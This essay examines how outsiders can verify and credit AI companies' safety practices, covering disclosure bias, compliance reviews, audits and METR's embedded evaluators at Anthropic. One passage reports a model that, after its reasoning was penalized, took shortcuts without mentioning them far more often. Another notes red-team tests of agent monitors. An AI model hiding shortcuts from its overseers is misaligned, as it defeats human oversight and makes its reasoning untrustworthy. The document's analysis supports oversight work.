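Despite these disadvantages, unannounced safeguards can still work. People using ChatGPT Agent were safer from the day OpenAI fixed the two flaws, even though the public account came later. When outsiders are unsure whether a safeguard exists, they should widen their estimate of its effect instead of setting it to zero. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that a company runs an undisclosed check, and that the check would prevent ten incidents a year. The expected effect is four incidents prevented a year, with a range from zero to ten. If records later show that the check had been running for three years, the analyst can credit the company with preventing all thirty.

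A company that wants credit for a safeguard it never announced should have to provide the evidence. Until it does, outsiders have no reason to take its word over that of a rival that publishes its results.

The objections about copying and reliance concern benefits that an announcement adds. A company that describes its safeguard can earn credit when others copy it, and one that commits to keeping it can earn credit for making it last. A company that announces nothing gets credit only for protecting its own users while the practice ran. In security, a company may not want to publish the details, because attackers would learn them too.

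A foundation could still reward only the safeguards that companies disclose, to encourage more disclosure. That may well be a good way to award money, but it does not establish who caused a safeguard.

The unannounced practices that come to light are not a fair sample. OpenAI wrote the account of its work with the two institutes and chose the examples in it, and companies seldom volunteer that they heard about a flaw and left it alone. It would be as wrong to assume that OpenAI's one-day repair was typical of the 154 undocumented cases as to assume that companies had ignored them all. Each of those findings needs its own evidence before anyone gets credit for a fix.

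## How far outsiders can verify practice

Most evidence about what AI developers do comes from the developers themselves, so a count of published safeguards reflects how much they disclose as well as what they do.

Suppose that 60 of 100 companies test their models for a certain danger, and half of those 60 say so publicly. Researchers who score public documents will find 30. A new transparency law then leads 90% of the companies that test to disclose it, and the researchers find 54. The same 60 companies were testing all along, but the scores make it look as if the law raised the share that test by 24 percentage points.

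*share seen = share that follow the practice × share of those that disclose it*

The formula can also hide an improvement. If a law with heavy fines persuades 20 more companies to test but makes their lawyers wary of disclosing it, the count could fall even though more companies are testing.

| Invented case | Companies that test | Share of those that disclose | Companies seen testing |
|---|---|---|---|
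| Before any law | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Law that changes only disclosure | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Law that increases testing but discourages disclosure | 80 | 30% | 24 |

The transparency law made a company's silence more informative. Before the law, 30 of the 70 silent companies (43%) were testing, compared with only 6 of 46 (13%) afterward.

The same arithmetic favors companies that disclose more. Suppose two developers each carry out 20 of 30 safeguards. The first discloses 18 of them and scores 60%, and the second discloses 10 and scores 33%. A third developer that carries out only 12 but discloses them all scores 40%, ahead of the second, which carries out 20. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House pledges have this weakness because they counted only what companies' own documents showed. The 86% figure from Casper and colleagues has it too, because it counted only fixes that companies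 publicly attributed to an evaluation.

Researchers could correct the count by checking some of the silent companies in confidence. In the first case, a random check of 14 of the 70 silent companies would find about six that test. That rate implies that 30 of the 70 test, and adding the 30 companies that disclosed gives the true total of 60. Only about 20 companies develop the most advanced models or have signed pledges about them, so it would be better to check all of those, though any such check requires someone with inside access.

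### Ways of checking

The methods below run roughly from the weakest assurance to the strongest.

| Method | What it sees | Who controls access | What it could prove about credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | What the company noticed and chose to publish | The company | That the company described a practice by a certain date |
| Journalists and leaks | Single decisions, often disputed ones | Sources inside the company | Who argued for or against a decision |
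| Whistleblowers | Work they did or watched | The employee, within the limits of contracts and law | That a practice lapsed, or who ordered it |
| Outside model evaluations | How a model or safeguard behaves in a test | The company, unless the product is public | That a safeguard worked or failed on a certain date |
| Compliance reviews | Whether conduct matches the company's framework | The company, through a contract | That a promised practice exists |
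| Full audits | Models, computing, management and staff | At present, the company | That a practice exists across the company, and perhaps when it began |

A company can report only the incidents it notices. Anthropic's first search through its hacking tests missed one of the four incidents, even though the company had every transcript. In September 2026, OpenAI set up a process for reporting incidents, and any such process has the same limit. What gets reported also depends on who decides what counts as an incident. If OpenAI reports more incidents next year, it may have had more of them, or its staff may have become better at spotting them.

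Still, some facts reach the public only because a company volunteers them. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that during one training run it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed its shortcuts openly 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read its reasoning might have wrongly concluded that training had made it more honest and credited Google for the improvement.

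Google says it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, and gave the accident as an example of why. An outsider who compared that policy with the model's behavior would have had no reason to suspect a gap. Finding the gap required knowledge of the training setup and a way to detect unreported shortcuts, and only insiders had both.

Journalists and whistleblowers can reveal why a company acted as well as what it did, which makes them unusually useful for assigning credit. The public knows that researchers' concerns led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because a head of safety said so when a reporter asked. But people seldom leak that a routine test went ahead as planned, so these accounts overrepresent conflict and failure.

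Outside evaluations can establish whether a safeguard works, which the other methods often miss. METR's *Updates* list two three-week exercises in which testers attacked a company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. One took place at Anthropic in March 2026, and the other, at OpenAI, appeared in October and included a tester from Redwood Research. Testers found new vulnerabilities in both. Such a test shows that the monitors exist and where they fail, but not who decided to build them.

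Testing a model alone can also mislead. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said that an agent's behavior depends partly on the software around the model, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that reviewers use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights.

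### Checking a company against its own framework

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) proposed that AI companies commission independent organizations to check whether the companies are following their safety frameworks. They distinguished these compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether a framework and the way a company applies it are good enough to control the risks. A compliance review can therefore detect policy–practice decoupling but not means–ends decoupling, which requires an adequacy review.

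A reviewer could look at four kinds of evidence. Organization charts and published policies show how a company intends to govern itself. Internal reports and system documentation show what procedures it has set up. Interviews help establish whether staff follow them, and code and monitoring systems show what the machines do. Homewood and colleagues sketch reviews at three levels of ambition.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
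|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | Accounting firm and AI evaluation firm | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Charts and public documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | All four kinds |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |

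Outsiders would learn little about practice from a minimalist review, because it would cover only what Meyer and Rowan called formal structure. To credit a developer's practice, they would need at least interviews, and preferably access to the code.

No one type of firm has all the skills needed for a compliance review. The large accounting firms have long experience of compliance work but know little about advanced AI. Evaluators such as METR know the models but had never carried out a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. The researchers suggest combining the two, although this would complicate contracts and make it less clear who is responsible for the result.

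Reviewers can also be wrong, and an auditor that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient. Suppose a reviewer passes every company that complies but also passes a quarter of those that don't. If 60 of 100 companies comply, 70 will pass, and 10 of those passes (14%) will be mistaken. If only 20 comply, 40 will pass, and half of those passes will be mistaken. People most need reviews in industries where few companies keep their promises, but a clean review is weaker evidence of compliance in those industries.

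Employees may also withhold information because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which people behaved dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward, and note that a product launch or a rising share price could have the same effect. However, staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to their own managers.

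Vague promises may be the hardest problem to fix from outside. Almost any conduct complies with a framework that says only that a company "may" consult experts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because companies do not make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Homewood and colleagues would have companies turn their frameworks into lists of specific controls that a reviewer could check, in which case whoever wrote the list would share the credit for the results.

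Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. A reviewer may therefore find high compliance that the review helped to produce, in which case the reviewer and whoever commissioned the review deserve part of the credit. Such a finding also does not establish that compliance was as high in earlier years, when no one expected a review.

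### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes that auditors verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against regulations and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use.

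*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the organization. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. In January, neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was technically or organizationally feasible.

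Until those levels become feasible, credit for a practice will rest partly on trust in the company that reports it, even after an audit. This includes audits by the outside auditors that companies in the 2026 White House accord are due to hire by 31 December. An AAL-1 audit may be enough to establish that a company runs a certain test, because faking a long series of test records would take many people. It is weaker evidence that the company has disclosed every failure, because one person may be able to hide a failure by not mentioning it.

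An audit also goes out of date, because a company can change a model, a filter or a monitoring rule the day after the auditors leave. The paper warns that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. A single visit cannot show that a company does something regularly. The paper recommends combining periodic audits with automated monitoring and new reviews after major releases or incidents.

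Publishing audit results matters as much as giving auditors access. If an AI company could withhold an unfavorable audit, as some users of hiring software did in New York, the public would see a sample skewed toward favorable results.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has made the most ambitious attempt so far to give outsiders access. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators access like that of employees. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that this had begun with METR. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space, and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside the largest banks.

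METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, communications with lawyers and model architectures, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. But EconoTimes points out that Anthropic decides whether something falls into one of the categories.

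Two METR publications from that autumn show what difference the terms made. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the company's August report. They had agreed to do so before the October announcement, under older terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

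| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews |
| Could Anthropic block publication? | Yes | No, under the announced terms |
| What Anthropic could redact | Any part | Any non-public information |
| What it redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The number of redactions is a misleading measure of how much outsiders could verify here. The review that Anthropic could have blocked was published without redactions, probably because the reviewers had seen less material that was sensitive. The heavily redacted assessment drew on far more evidence, and METR could share its main conclusions freely.

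It is also unclear whether the assessment followed the announced limits on redaction. METR describes a right to redact any non-public information, which sounds wider than a few narrow categories. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The two descriptions may be consistent, or the assessment may have run under different terms because the work began before the announcement. Outsiders can at least ask, because METR had the right to disclose how much Anthropic had removed.

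Some critics think the arrangement is mostly for show. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is hard to answer, because Anthropic can send METR's evaluators away, which a bank cannot do to its examiners. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, and such support might eventually change that.

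The point about staffing has some support too. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The charge that METR is too close to the companies is less convincing. METR accepts free use of their models but no money, and it has disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but argued that the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data, and a reader of the public version could hardly have made the same case.

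METR's reviews can also change what a company writes. After examining an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said in May that it expected the company to revise the public version in the ways its updated review anticipated. With dated copies of the report and the review, outsiders could fairly easily trace METR's contribution to the revised text, but they could not tell from those copies alone whether Anthropic had also changed its practice.

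### From a verified practice to its cause

Even complete access would mostly show that a practice exists. Finding a cause is much harder, as METR's assessment shows. Bot Mutiny reports that, after spending weeks inside Anthropic and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though the evaluators would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and called that figure substantially uncertain.

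Someone who looked only at public announcements could misjudge why Anthropic let METR in. METR's staff started work there on 12 August, before both Amodei's promise in September and the White House accord of 29 September, so neither can have led to that decision. The promise may still have helped METR obtain wider access or the right to publish without a veto. Comparing the contract METR signed in August with its terms in October would help show whether it did.

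Other safeguards need the same kind of evidence, above all internal records dated before and after a company adopted a text.

| Dated record | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Logs of a test from before the text | The text did not start the test, though it may have kept it going |
| A budget request that cites the text, followed by the first test | The text helped to start the test |
| A plan to drop a test, withdrawn after a lawyer pointed to the text | The text preserved the test |
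| An evaluator's report, followed by a fix for the flaw it describes | The evaluator helped to cause the fix |
| A fix already under way when the report arrived | The evaluator deserves little credit for the fix |

Even a dated budget request that cites SB 53 may not show that the law prompted the engineer to ask for money for a test. The engineer may cite the law because the finance department responds to legal duties, but would have asked anyway. If the department had refused two earlier requests and approved the one that cited the law, though, the law affected the funding decision, whatever the engineer's motives were.
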